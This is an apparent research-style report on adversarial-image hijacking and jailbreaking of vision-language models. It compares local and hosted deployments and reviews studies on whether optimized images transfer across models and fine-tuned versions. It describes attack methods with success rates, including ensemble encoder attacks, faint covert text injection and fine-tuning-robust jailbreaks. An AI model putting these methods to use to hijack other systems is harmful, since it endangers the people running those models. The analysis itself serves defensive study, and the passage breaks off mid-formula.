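According to Ollama's documentation, users update a model by running the download command again. The program downloads its own updates on macOS and Windows, but Linux users have to rerun an installation script. A person can therefore have the newest version of the program and a two-year-old model.

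Operators of local models can be slow to learn about a security fix, as a recent flaw in Ollama shows. An attacker could send a malformed model file to an exposed server and steal data from its memory, including other people's conversations with the model, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). About 300,000 servers were exposed. Ollama fixed the flaw nearly three months before the public became aware of it, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. The researcher who found the flaw had warned Ollama that releasing the fix without marking it as a security update would leave operators exposed. No release note marked the fix as urgent, and operators' security scanners had no entry for the flaw.

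Even automatic updates can be a problem. Researchers found that Ollama's Windows updater installed files without checking that they were genuine. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw was still unfixed when it became public, so users were advised to turn automatic updates off.

These were ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can correct in a few lines. A model's vulnerability to adversarial images is in its weights. To fix it, the developer would have to retrain the model and persuade people to download a file of many gigabytes, and the new version might be vulnerable to other images. An operator who uses a filter can replace it more quickly.

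The developer may not know whom to persuade. According to Casper and colleagues, open-weight models pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, which makes it hard to trace where they end up and who is accountable for harm. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of up to 19 percent of the machines it found, and warning their owners would be difficult. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes new copies harder to get but does not affect existing ones.

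Some people choose open weights because nobody else can cut off their access to a model on their own computers. Customers who relied on Fable 5 in June 2026, by contrast, lost access to it until July 1 through no fault of their own.

### Hosted models with open weights, and attacks on closed ones

Many people use open-weight models through a host. Ollama, for example, began offering cloud models in September 2025 so users could run models too large for a personal computer. A host can filter images, keep logs and switch all its customers to a corrected version at once. An attacker still has the weights but must also get past filters they may not be able to inspect.

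When a customer rents a server and installs a model on it, the cloud company can shut the server down or cut off its network access. SentinelLABS notes that nobody has such powers over a computer on a home connection. But the cloud company doesn't normally see the images the customer gives the model, so in this respect the customer is in the same position as someone running the model on their own computer.

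Closed hosted models can also be hijacked. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's system card reports a test using 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models through their public interfaces, so OpenAI's own protections may or may not have been active.

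In addition to written instructions, open weights let an attacker hijack a model with a faintly altered image made using gradients, and a local copy has no provider to respond to the attack. A local copy is therefore more exposed than the same model behind a well-run service. This doesn't always hold between different models, since a robust open-weight model may well be harder to hijack with written instructions than a weak closed one.

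### The person who wants the safeguards off, and the person who wants them on

Casper and colleagues limit their research agenda to safeguards that users cannot easily turn off, which excludes filters released with an open-weight model. This makes sense for misuse, because someone who wants a model to help with a crime will delete the filter. The developer's best hope is then to change the weights so that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or is hard to retrain.

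A filter that would be useless against a determined misuser could still protect millions of ordinary users from hijacks, provided it came with the model and was on by default. The victim of a hijack is the person running the model, who has every reason to leave the filter on. The attacker wants it off but controls only an image. Much writing on open weights overlooks this difference between misuse and hijacking.

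Most people probably don't try to remove protections. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules, or about 0.1 percent of the total. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions and people can download models already stripped of safeguards. But even if it were many times higher, a great many operators would still have just accepted the default settings.

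Those defaults are often sparse. Ollama has no password protection unless the operator adds it, according to Cyera. Several developers release filters for others to use, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard, according to Casper and colleagues. But these are separate models that an operator has to know about and set up. They also may not detect an altered photograph, since a filter that looks for dangerous requests is not necessarily designed to detect altered images. Developers choose at release whether to build protections into the standard download.

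Three of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues discuss do little for someone whose model reads a malicious image: removing dangerous material from the training data, making weights resist retraining, and testing how easily people can alter a model. Releasing a model in stages could help if testers looked for hijacks before the weights became public. Tools for tracing which models descend from which could also help, because they would show who else needs a warning.

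Anthropic says that its misuse filters for Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests. Users of a hosted model have to accept this, but someone running a model locally can switch such a filter off. If the same program also screens images for hijacking attempts, the user loses that protection too, perhaps without realising it.

### Four kinds of deployment

The differences depend on who runs the model, whether its weights are public and whether the machine has a connection.

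| | Closed, hosted | Open-weight, hosted | Local, connected | Local, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker have the weights? | No | Yes, unless the host runs a private version | Yes, unless the operator runs a private version | Yes, unless the operator runs a private version |
| Who can filter images and actions? | The provider | The host | The operator | The operator |
| Who can notice an attack? | The provider, across all customers | The host, across its own customers | The operator | The operator |
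| How does a fix arrive? | The provider changes the service | The host changes the service | The operator installs it | Someone carries it to the machine |
| Can anyone else withdraw the model? | Yes | The host can stop offering it, but other copies remain | No | No |
| Can a hijack send data out? | Yes, if the model has suitable tools | Yes, if the model has suitable tools | Yes, if the model has suitable tools | Not directly |

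Local deployments with internet access look the most at risk because the attacker can design images using the exact model the victim runs, the victim may have no filter, and a hijacked agent can reach the internet. SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of the exposed machines offered tool use, meaning the model could call other software, but it did not report how many of those also accepted images.

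People sometimes call a model "offline" when they only mean that it doesn't send their questions to an AI company. If the model can use the computer's internet connection, it belongs in the third column.

### What being offline does and does not prevent

Disconnecting a machine from all networks blocks some attacks completely. Bailey and colleagues designed a hijack that makes the model write a command to email the user's words to the attacker. Without a network, the command fails and the attacker gets nothing. Restricting outgoing traffic, which Cyera recommends for Ollama servers, gives a connected machine part of this protection.

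Isolation is less complete on an internal network with no link to the internet. A hijacked agent there could still send a confidential file to a colleague who shouldn't see it. Data can also leave the network later if the model copies something private into a report and someone emails the report from another computer.

Once a malicious image is on the machine, it doesn't need a connection. It might arrive on a USB stick, in a batch of scanned documents or in a photo collection downloaded before disconnecting. Bailey and colleagues' other hijacks, which make the model repeat a chosen sentence or treat a falsehood as true, would work just as well offline because they send nothing out. An image that makes the model recommend a particular stock would also work offline, because it relies on the user to act on the recommendation. If the model can edit or delete files, a hijack could damage those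 too.

Being offline also makes fixes slower. The computer cannot download a new model or a new version of the program, and the operator may not hear that one is available. Someone has to download the files on another computer, check that they are genuine and carry them across. Until then the model stays unchanged, while attackers elsewhere can keep experimenting with the same weights.

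## Whether an input made for one model works on an unrelated model

Someone who posts an altered photo for strangers to find doesn't know which model they use. It could be Qwen, Gemma, Kimi or a hosted service. The number of people the photo can harm therefore depends on how well it works on models other than the one it was made for.

Images altered to make a model misidentify their content often work on models the attacker has never had access to. Images meant to make a model carry out a command have mostly failed on other models, though in 2026 researchers reported some ways to make them work.

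### A worked example

Imagine a very simple model that looks at a picture of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. A high score means "dog". Pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens the rest. The score then rises by

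10,000 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 3.1.

Now give the same altered picture to a second model with its own weights. Where the two models' weights have the same sign, the change still helps the attacker. Where the signs differ, it hurts by the same amount. If the signs agree on a share a of the pixels, the second score rises by

(2a − 1) × 3.1.

If the two models agree on 95 percent of pixels, the second model's score moves by about 2.8, so the attack works nearly as well as before. If they agree on 60 percent, the score moves by about 0.6. Two unrelated models agree on about half the pixels by chance, so the second score typically moves by only about 0.03, in either direction.

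Whether a rise of 0.6 is enough depends on the picture's original score. If the second model answers "dog" at any score above zero, the attack succeeds on a picture that originally scored −0.5 but fails on one that scored −2.

An attacker who has several models can do better by moving each pixel in the direction that raises the score on most of them. Suppose each model's direction matches that of the victim's model for 60 percent of pixels, and that the mismatches are independent across models. With three models, the majority direction is right for about 65 percent of pixels and the victim's score rises by 0.9. With nine, it is right for 73 percent and the score rises by 1.5.

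Taking a majority vote among the attacker's models doesn't help if they have nothing in common with the victim's, because the majority is then right only half the time, however many models vote. An image built on eight unrelated models still raises the score of each by about 0.9, but leaves a ninth almost unchanged.

A real neural network is more complicated than the weighted sum in the example, and an image that an attacker has refined over many steps may depend on peculiarities of one network. Real weights differ in size as well as sign, so two models' disagreement on a few heavily weighted pixels can outweigh their agreement on thousands of others. The models may also shrink the image differently before they process it. The example has only one score, whereas a model that writes a sentence must choose a series of tokens. The example also doesn't show how far real models agree, which researchers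 can find out only by testing them.

### Commands on models the attacker didn't use

Bailey and colleagues failed to transfer fixed-string images from LLaVA to BLIP-2 or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. They then optimized a single image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP by minimizing the sum of the two models' losses. They started from a black or random image and set no limit on how much it could change.

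The image produced the attacker's exact sentence 99.8 percent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 percent on InstructBLIP. It scored 0 percent on BLIP-2, which the researchers had left out of the search for the image. They had chosen the image from several runs because it had the lowest loss on BLIP-2, so it failed to transfer even though the selection favoured transfer. In informal tests, their images that planted a false belief didn't transfer either.

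The image had some effect on BLIP-2, whose loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the search. If that loss is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from under 1 percent to between 2 and 5 percent. This resembles the 60 percent case in the example, where the effect is real but weak. Producing an exact sentence requires much higher probabilities. Even a model that chose each token correctly 80 percent of the time would complete a twelve-token sentence without a mistake only about 7 percent of the time. Bailey and colleagues took the falling loss as a sign that a larger set of models might produce images that transfer.

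Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images made to jailbreak one model also work on others. They used more than 40 open-weight models, including 18 new ones that they released. Most came from Prismatic, a family of research models that combines various vision encoders with various language models, so the researchers could check whether an image transfers more easily between models that share a component.

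For each jailbreak, the researchers searched for an image that made helpful answers to a list of harmful requests more likely. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how helpful the model's answers were.

In one set of tests, researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was built on, but none had much effect on any other model. This held even when two models had the same vision encoder or the same language model, and whether or not the language model had been through safety training. A shared, frozen encoder is evidently not enough for jailbreaks to transfer, though it had seemed a good reason to expect that they would.

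The team then built images using eight models at once, and did this for three sets of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set, even with requests that the search hadn't used, but failed on every model outside the set. Continuing the search for much longer didn't help. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks fail to carry over to other models because the attacker has too many images to choose from. A well-known text attack, which does carry over between language models, chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, giving roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has about 10^2,000,000 possible versions. Vast numbers of these probably jailbreak any given model for reasons specific to that model, and the search stops at one of them. Requiring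 the image to work on eight models rules out some of these images but leaves far more than enough for the search to find one. The eight unrelated models in the worked example show the same pattern.

This is a conjecture that the team didn't test directly, but it fits the finding that eight models were no harder to jailbreak than one. If the search had been running out of suitable images, each extra model should have slowed it.

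The paper does not rule out transfer attacks against vision-language models. The researchers lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches. They did get partial transfer between nearly identical models, but that result matters more for fine-tuned versions of a model than for unrelated models.

The tests also covered only jailbreaks, and hijacks could behave differently. A jailbreak is harder because it has to overcome any training to refuse, but easier because any harmful and helpful answer counts, whereas a hijack may need an exact web address. Safety training made no difference to transfer in these tests, so it probably doesn't explain the failures. Hijacks that need exact wording would then have at least as much trouble transferring, as the zero on BLIP-2 suggests.

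### Changing what an unfamiliar model sees

Misperception attacks have done much better, and for these the attacker needs only public vision encoders, not a complete vision-language model. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that an encoder f produces for an image x. The attacker chooses a target picture and looks for an altered image x′ that makes

Σ sim(f(x′), f(target)), added up over several public encoders f,

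as large as possible within the perturbation budget. Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker hopes that the victim's encoder will then also represent the altered image much like the target.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used this method with public CLIP encoders. They deliberately chose a technique from 2016 to show how little skill an attacker needs. They tested the images on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. In most tests, they changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

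One test used photos of ten public figures. The researchers made nine altered versions of each photo, each meant to pass for a different one of the other nine people. Four models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96 percent of cases. They named the intended wrong person less often, from 22 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 54 percent for Grok 4.2. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people.

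Another test used eight photographs of famous historical events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing. The researchers altered these to match the words "fake news" instead of a target picture, and asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 percent and Grok 4.2 in 97.5 percent. Each photograph accounts for 12.5 percent of a model's answers, so one photograph can change these figures considerably. The researchers also altered a picture of a $50 watch to resemble a Rolex. All the models they tested then recommended it over a $440 Casio, which the models had previously preferred.

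The researchers chose the pictures and targets by hand, so the rates don't describe an average photograph. They argue that a real attacker would do even better, because the attacker could choose to publish only the images that work.

Text in an image makes the attack harder. When the researchers altered only the photo in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models read the surrounding text. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but failed when the question was about what the article said. To make the models mistake a box of medicine for a different drug, the researchers had to allow larger changes to the image, up to 32 steps instead of 8.

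Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested more models, including newer ones. They used three public CLIP encoders to alter 1,000 small images, with changes of up to 16 steps. Each image had a target text, such as a description of a different scene. An attack counted as a success if another AI model scored the attacked model's caption as more than half similar to the target text.

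| Closed model | Success | Open-weight model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | Qwen3-VL-235B | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | Qwen3-VL-30B | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | Qwen3.8 27B | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12% | Gemma 3-4B | 25% |

The attack worked slightly better on the open-weight models, averaging 51 percent against 44 percent on the closed ones. However, some of the open-weight models were larger versions of Qwen3-VL, and the attack uses a small Qwen3-VL model to decide which parts of the picture to change first, so these models were not entirely unrelated to it.

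OpenAI's models became steadily harder to fool from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Luna, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was easier to fool than Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates also depend heavily on the attack method. Two older attacks in the same comparison never succeeded more than 7 percent of the time on any of the fourteen models, so a low success rate shows only that one particular attack failed.

An attacker who will accept any wrong description can succeed more often. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, used one public CLIP encoder and reached success rates of 55 percent on LLaVA, 39 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and 41 percent on InternVL3. Against closed models, they used three encoders and varied the image at random during the search, reaching 80 percent on GPT-4o, 67 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82 percent on GPT-5.4. The closed models faced a stronger attack, so these figures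 don't show that they are easier to fool. The limit of 8 steps applied to the average change across the picture, so the researchers could change the most important areas by more.

Some of the attacked models may be related to CLIP, since OpenAI made CLIP and developers of closed models rarely say which encoder they use. But the attacks also worked on models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and a shared encoder is unlikely to explain all of these results.

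### Why perception carries over more easily

Part of the difference comes from how precise the output needs to be. In the test with public figures, the models usually failed to identify the right person, but they gave the name the attacker chose only about a quarter to a half of the time. Many wordings can produce a caption close to a target text, but a single wrong token can make a command to send an email useless.

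A second reason is that different vision encoders learn similar features. Developers train them on huge collections of pictures, often with captions, so two encoders should use roughly similar features to recognize a dog. This corresponds to the 60 percent case in the worked example, where building the image on several models helps. Altered images also often contain faint visible traces of the target, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues observed, so to some extent they do look slightly like it.

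Encoders are far from fully agreeing on which parts of a picture matter. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compares the fifth of the picture most important to CLIP with the fifth that LLaVA relies on when it writes. The overlap was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as two random choices would give. Areas that matched a written description of the picture overlapped with LLaVA's about twice as much. An attack that concentrated its changes in those areas succeeded on LLaVA 55 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the best earlier attack.

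The connector may be the main obstacle to transferring commands between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal description of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second model gives the same answer to every input, but its internal descriptions and weights are the first model's, rotated in the same way.

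Changing the input affects both models equally, because they compute the same function. If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the internal description, the first model's answer moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second movement is zero on average. For the δ that works best on the first model, the second movement is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, where H is the number of values in the description. With 4,096 values, that is about 1 percent.

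Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects a language model much like a direct change to its internal representations. Each model's connector converts image data for the language model in its own way. Among the several models they compared, no two had similar representations of the same images just after the connector. They then bypassed the encoder and connector and searched for jailbreaks in the data fed directly to the language model. These jailbreaks did carry over to other models. Text jailbreaks also carried over between Prismatic models, although success ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the model.

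This explanation must also account for why misperception images carry over, since they go through the same connectors. Misperception images may carry over because connectors are trained to pass on what a picture shows. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until an encoder's output is nearly the same as for a cat, the connector treats it as it would a real cat, whatever numbers that model uses for cats. An image that forces a sentence probably works differently, by giving the encoder's output a form that ordinary pictures don't produce. How a connector and a language model react to that form depends on accidents of their training, so there is no reason to expect another pair to react the same way.

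This reading fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. The simple mathematics also assumes that two models differ only by a rotation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ in other ways. They tested only models with a separate connector, but they mention that a team led by Rando also failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that process images and text together from the start.

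### Ways around the obstacle

An attacker with too many images to choose from should benefit from narrowing the choice. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* by moving, turning and resizing the pattern at random during the search and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This rules out fragile patterns and favours robust ones such as letters and shapes. They also rewarded answers close in meaning to the desired one, not only those that matched its exact words.

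They report that a jailbreak image built this way on a single model transferred well to others. They tested six open-weight models, from the Qwen, LLaVA, Kimi and GLM families, and three small or older closed ones. This result contradicts the idea that image jailbreaks cannot transfer and supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion about limiting the search.

This method is less useful for hijacks than for jailbreaks. The pattern sits on a blank background, not hidden in a photograph that someone might download. Someone jailbreaking a model doesn't need to hide the pattern, but a third party usually does. The method also rewards output with the right meaning rather than exact wording, so an attacker could probably use it to make a model recommend a product, but not to make it produce an exact email address.

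Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closer to a hijack. They write the attacker's sentence faintly into the picture. They found that this writing alone had little effect unless the user asked the model whether the image contained text, so they also alter the rest of the picture until public encoders represent the picture much as they represent the sentence itself and an image of the sentence in plain type.

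The method puts a command into an image as words the model can read. It doesn't depend on how a particular language model responds to unusual image data, because the model only has to read the words and treat them as an instruction or an answer. Visible instructions in images already work on many closed models. Good reading ability protects models against some misperception attacks, but it makes them more vulnerable to this method.

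Ding and colleagues tested the method on closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, without access to their weights. They report that it made these models produce the attacker's chosen sentences far more reliably than earlier methods did. They counted an output as a success if it contained or implied the attacker's sentence, which is a looser standard than the exact match Bailey and colleagues required, so a garbled web address might pass. The result still makes it unsafe to assume that a hidden command can affect only the model it was built on. Commands in the form of faint writing can work on other models, though commands that depend on one model's quirks still seem to work only on that model.

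### Building one image for several models

With open-weight models, an attacker can often avoid the need for transfer by including every likely target model in the search for an adversarial input. Bailey and colleagues controlled two models with one image, and Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke eight. Each step of the search takes more computation with eight models because all of them have to process the image, but the number of steps hardly grew.

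A few model families account for much local use, so an attacker could download the popular vision-language models from each, optimize one image against all of them and post it. Failures to transfer to other models would then mainly protect people who run uncommon ones.

It is uncertain how well this would work with today's models. Schaeffer and colleagues could change their images freely and used mostly small research models of similar design. An attacker who wants the photo to look normal can change it much less, and would have to allow for models that resize images differently. In the tests by Bailey and colleagues, the shared image was less reliable on one of its two models than on the other. The largest open-weight models also need so much memory that few attackers could include several of them in one search.

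## Whether an input made for a base model works on its fine-tuned versions

Many people run only fine-tuned versions of a base model, which someone has trained further, for example to write in Tamil, read X-rays or answer questions about a company's products. If whoever fine-tuned the model keeps the new weights private, an attacker has only the base model's weights to work with.

Adversarial images made on a base model sometimes work almost as well on its fine-tuned versions and sometimes fail completely. The outcome seems to depend mostly on which parts of the model fine-tuning changed and by how much. Attackers who plan for fine-tuning do far better than those who don't.

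### What a fine-tuned version inherits

A fine-tuned version begins identical to its base and, in terms of the earlier weighted-sum example, usually still agrees with it on most pixels afterwards. To see where they can differ, write the model's answer to an image x and a text t as

M(x, t) = G(h(f(x)), t),

where f is the vision encoder, h the connector and G the language model. If fine-tuning leaves f alone, an altered image x′ produces exactly the same numbers f(x′) in the fine-tuned version as in the base. Any difference in the answer has to come from h or G. If fine-tuning changes f as well, the connector and language model receive different numbers, and a pattern that the attacker tuned to them may be lost.

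Developers often freeze the encoder, as the maker of *LVR SFT v3*, a modified version of Qwen3-VL-4B, did.

If fine-tuning leaves the encoder frozen, misperception attacks should carry over almost automatically, because the encoder's output for the adversarial image, f(x′), still resembles its output for the attacker's target picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the encoder. It was effective against several complete models and took much less memory and time than an attack that also backpropagates through the language model.

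The effects of images that carry commands are harder to predict, because fine-tuning can change how the connector and language model respond to them even when the encoder stays the same.

### Models that differ in one detail of training

After failing to transfer image jailbreaks between 30 different models, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They used four small models with the same CLIP encoder, language model and random starting values for the connector. One was trained on a standard dataset of image questions and answers, and the others on that dataset plus one or two other datasets.

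The researchers made a jailbreak image using the first model and tried it on the other three. On those three, the score for harmful and helpful answers, as graded by Claude 3 Opus, rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The score on the first model was about 87.5 percent, so roughly a third to three-fifths of the image's effect carried over.

These models are related, but none of them started from a finished version of another. In a second test, which was closer to fine-tuning, the team attacked a model after one pass through its training data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. The image worked best on versions trained for only another quarter or half pass. After three passes the score was about 40 percent, not much above the 30 percent or so without an attack.

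That may exaggerate how quickly an image stops working when a finished model is fine-tuned. The connector started from random values and was probably still changing quickly after one pass. People who fine-tune a released model usually make smaller changes to a network that has already settled.

The third test compared two training methods. One trains the connector first and then the connector and language model together, while the other trains both in a single stage. An image made on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from the same values and neither method retrains the encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point. The result supports the view that the connector is the main obstacle to transferring commands.

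Finally, the researchers took nine of these closely related models, chose one as the target and made an image using the other eight. The score on the target came close to the maximum, except when the target was the two-stage model, where the attack still failed completely. Using two similar models worked better than using one, and eight worked better than two, although using eight dissimilar models had brought no such benefit. An attacker could probably apply the same method by collecting public fine-tuned versions of a popular base model, but Schaeffer and colleagues have no precise definition of how similar the models need to be.

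### Visual Memory Injection on two fine-tuned versions

Schlarmann and Hein took the slightly altered images that make Qwen3-VL-8B recommend GameStop shares and tested them, unchanged, on two versions that other teams had fine-tuned, SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and QoQ-Med3 for medicine. The images worked about as often as on Qwen3-VL itself. Schlarmann and Hein reported this only for the stock recommendation, so the phone, car and party recommendations might transfer less well.

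SEA-LION's training helps explain the result. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4 8B VL* page, the developers used about nine million instructions and answers, mainly text, and also merged models. Text never passes through the vision encoder, so training on it is unlikely to change the encoder much. The developers tested SEA-LION on photographs from the region and found that it had kept the base model's ability to describe and answer questions about them. It apparently also kept a weakness of the base model, and the developers say they did not test it against adversarial prompts.

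It is harder to explain why the images still worked on the medical model, QoQ-Med3. In *QoQ-Med*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the full model on scans, heart recordings and medical text, using 2.61 million question-and-answer pairs. If QoQ-Med3 had the same kind of training, its vision encoder probably changed too. The change may have been slight, because the earlier version's training adjusted the weights in very small steps and penalized drifting away from the original model's answers.

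### Retraining one part at a time

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned different combinations of Qwen2-VL's parts on 3,927 examples designed to make it safer, then tried jailbreak images made on the base model against each resulting version. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who forced exact sentences from four open models.) They used 520 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave a set phrase of agreement and didn't refuse. The table shows the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

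| Image made on the base model | Base model | Language model retrained | Language model and connector retrained | Language model and encoder retrained | Everything retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 16/255 | 84.7% | 41.2% | 42.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, up to 32/255 | 96.9% | 53.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, up to 64/255 | 97.2% | 70.8% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, no limit | 98.8% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
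| Tailored to survive fine-tuning, no limit | 99.7% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 86.5% |

Ordinary images never worked once the encoder had been retrained, and the same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model. The safety examples alone can't explain this, because the images still worked about half the time on versions trained on the same examples with a frozen encoder. Retraining the connector along with the language model made almost no difference.

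Allowing larger changes to the image did not reliably raise the success rate. On the larger model with only its language part retrained, removing the 64-step limit on changes lowered success from 71 to 43 percent, but on the smaller model it raised success from 31 to 52 percent. A less restricted image can fit the base model more closely without working any better on its fine-tuned versions.

The tailored attack still succeeded 86.5 percent of the time on the fully retrained 7-billion-parameter model and 96.4 percent on the smaller one, but it combined the image with extra wording in the user's request. Without that wording, success on the larger model fell to 17.7 percent. The wording alone achieved 1.9 percent. The 17.7 percent figure is more relevant to hijacking, because someone who posts an image for strangers can't choose what those strangers type, whereas someone jailbreaking a model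 can type anything.

The image alone worked much better when the researchers didn't require an exact phrase. They gave the same fully retrained model 1,225 openings known to provoke toxic text and asked it to continue them. By one automated measure, the share of toxic continuations rose from 5 percent with no attack to 49 percent with the tailored image. Ordinary images slightly lowered the share.

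Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger model on 205,000 general examples, none of them meant to improve safety. When they retrained only the language model, ordinary images succeeded 4 to 35 percent of the time, while the tailored attack with its extra wording succeeded 99 percent of the time. When they retrained every part of the model, the tailored attack succeeded 91 percent of the time with the extra wording and 52.5 percent without it.

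Retraining on the general examples also weakened the model's safeguards. With no attack, the version with a retrained language model failed to refuse 45 percent of harmful requests, up from 0.4 percent for the base. With the most faintly altered image, the figure was 91 percent, though the set phrase appeared only 3.5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the general loss of safety. The rise from 45 to 91 percent suggests that the image still influenced the model, but no longer enough to control its wording.

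Images made on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation from the same company. Models with the same brand name aren't necessarily fine-tuned versions of one another. Schlarmann and Hein list a custom vision encoder for Qwen2.5-VL and one from the SigLIP 2 family for Qwen3-VL, so the type of encoder changed between those two successive generations.

### Reconciling the results

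| Test | Parts that changed | How well the images carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, extra data | Connector and language model | Partly |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, longer training | Connector and language model | Less and less |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, two stages | Connector and language model, in a different order | Not at all |
| Schlarmann and Hein, SEA-LION | Mainly the language model | About as well as on the base |
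| Schlarmann and Hein, QoQ-Med3 | Probably everything, but slightly | About as well as on the base |
| Wang and colleagues, 3,927 examples | Language model | 27–71% for ordinary images |
| Wang and colleagues, 205,000 examples | Language model | 4–35% for ordinary images |
| Wang and colleagues, 3,927 examples | Language model and encoder, with or without the connector | 0% for ordinary images, 87–97% for the tailored attack |

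Retraining the encoder reduced the effectiveness of ordinary images the most, as the formula for M suggests. Judging by the QoQ-Med3 result, this is probably not a rule, and an image may still work after very small changes to the encoder.

Retraining the connector had little effect on Wang and colleagues' attack, but Schaeffer and colleagues' attack failed completely on a model trained in a different order. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues adjusted a finished connector. The connector in the two-stage model had developed differently almost from the beginning, so it may have come to represent images differently.

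The amount of training doesn't fully explain whether an attack still works after fine-tuning. SEA-LION was trained on nine million examples and stayed vulnerable, while 205,000 were enough to block most ordinary adversarial images in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The type of data may be one reason. The 205,000 examples were questions about images, which teach a model new ways of responding to them, whereas SEA-LION's were mostly text. Merging may also have kept SEA-LION closer to its base model. The attacks differed too. Visual Memory Injection searches for images that work in conversations of many lengths, which may make them more robust in general, and it counted any answer that recommended GameStop as a success, without requiring an exact sentence.

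The studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Testing the GameStop images on versions of Qwen3-VL that each have only one part retrained would help.

The zeros in the table are weak reassurance for someone running a private fine-tuned version. The tested images were not designed to work on fine-tuned versions, and an attacker who knows that people fine-tune a popular base model has good reason to design images that do.

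### Text attacks show the same family pattern

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that text jailbreaks also work much better on fine-tuned versions of the model they were made on than on versions of other models. They made prompts on several base models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. They could also predict fairly simply, from the base model's internal state, which prompts would work on its fine-tuned versions. An attacker could therefore discard the weak prompts without access to any fine-tuned version.

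Gupta and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern when they tried text jailbreaks on 16 vision-language models. The jailbreaks tended to work better on models that shared a language model with the ones they were developed on, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. A vision-language model can therefore inherit weaknesses from two earlier models. For instance, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 combines a language model from the Qwen3 family with an encoder from outside it, so text attacks made on Qwen3 might work on it even if images made on Qwen3-VL don't.

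### Merged models

People also make new models by merging, which means combining the parameters of several fine-tuned versions without further training. In the simplest method, the merged parameters are

θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …,

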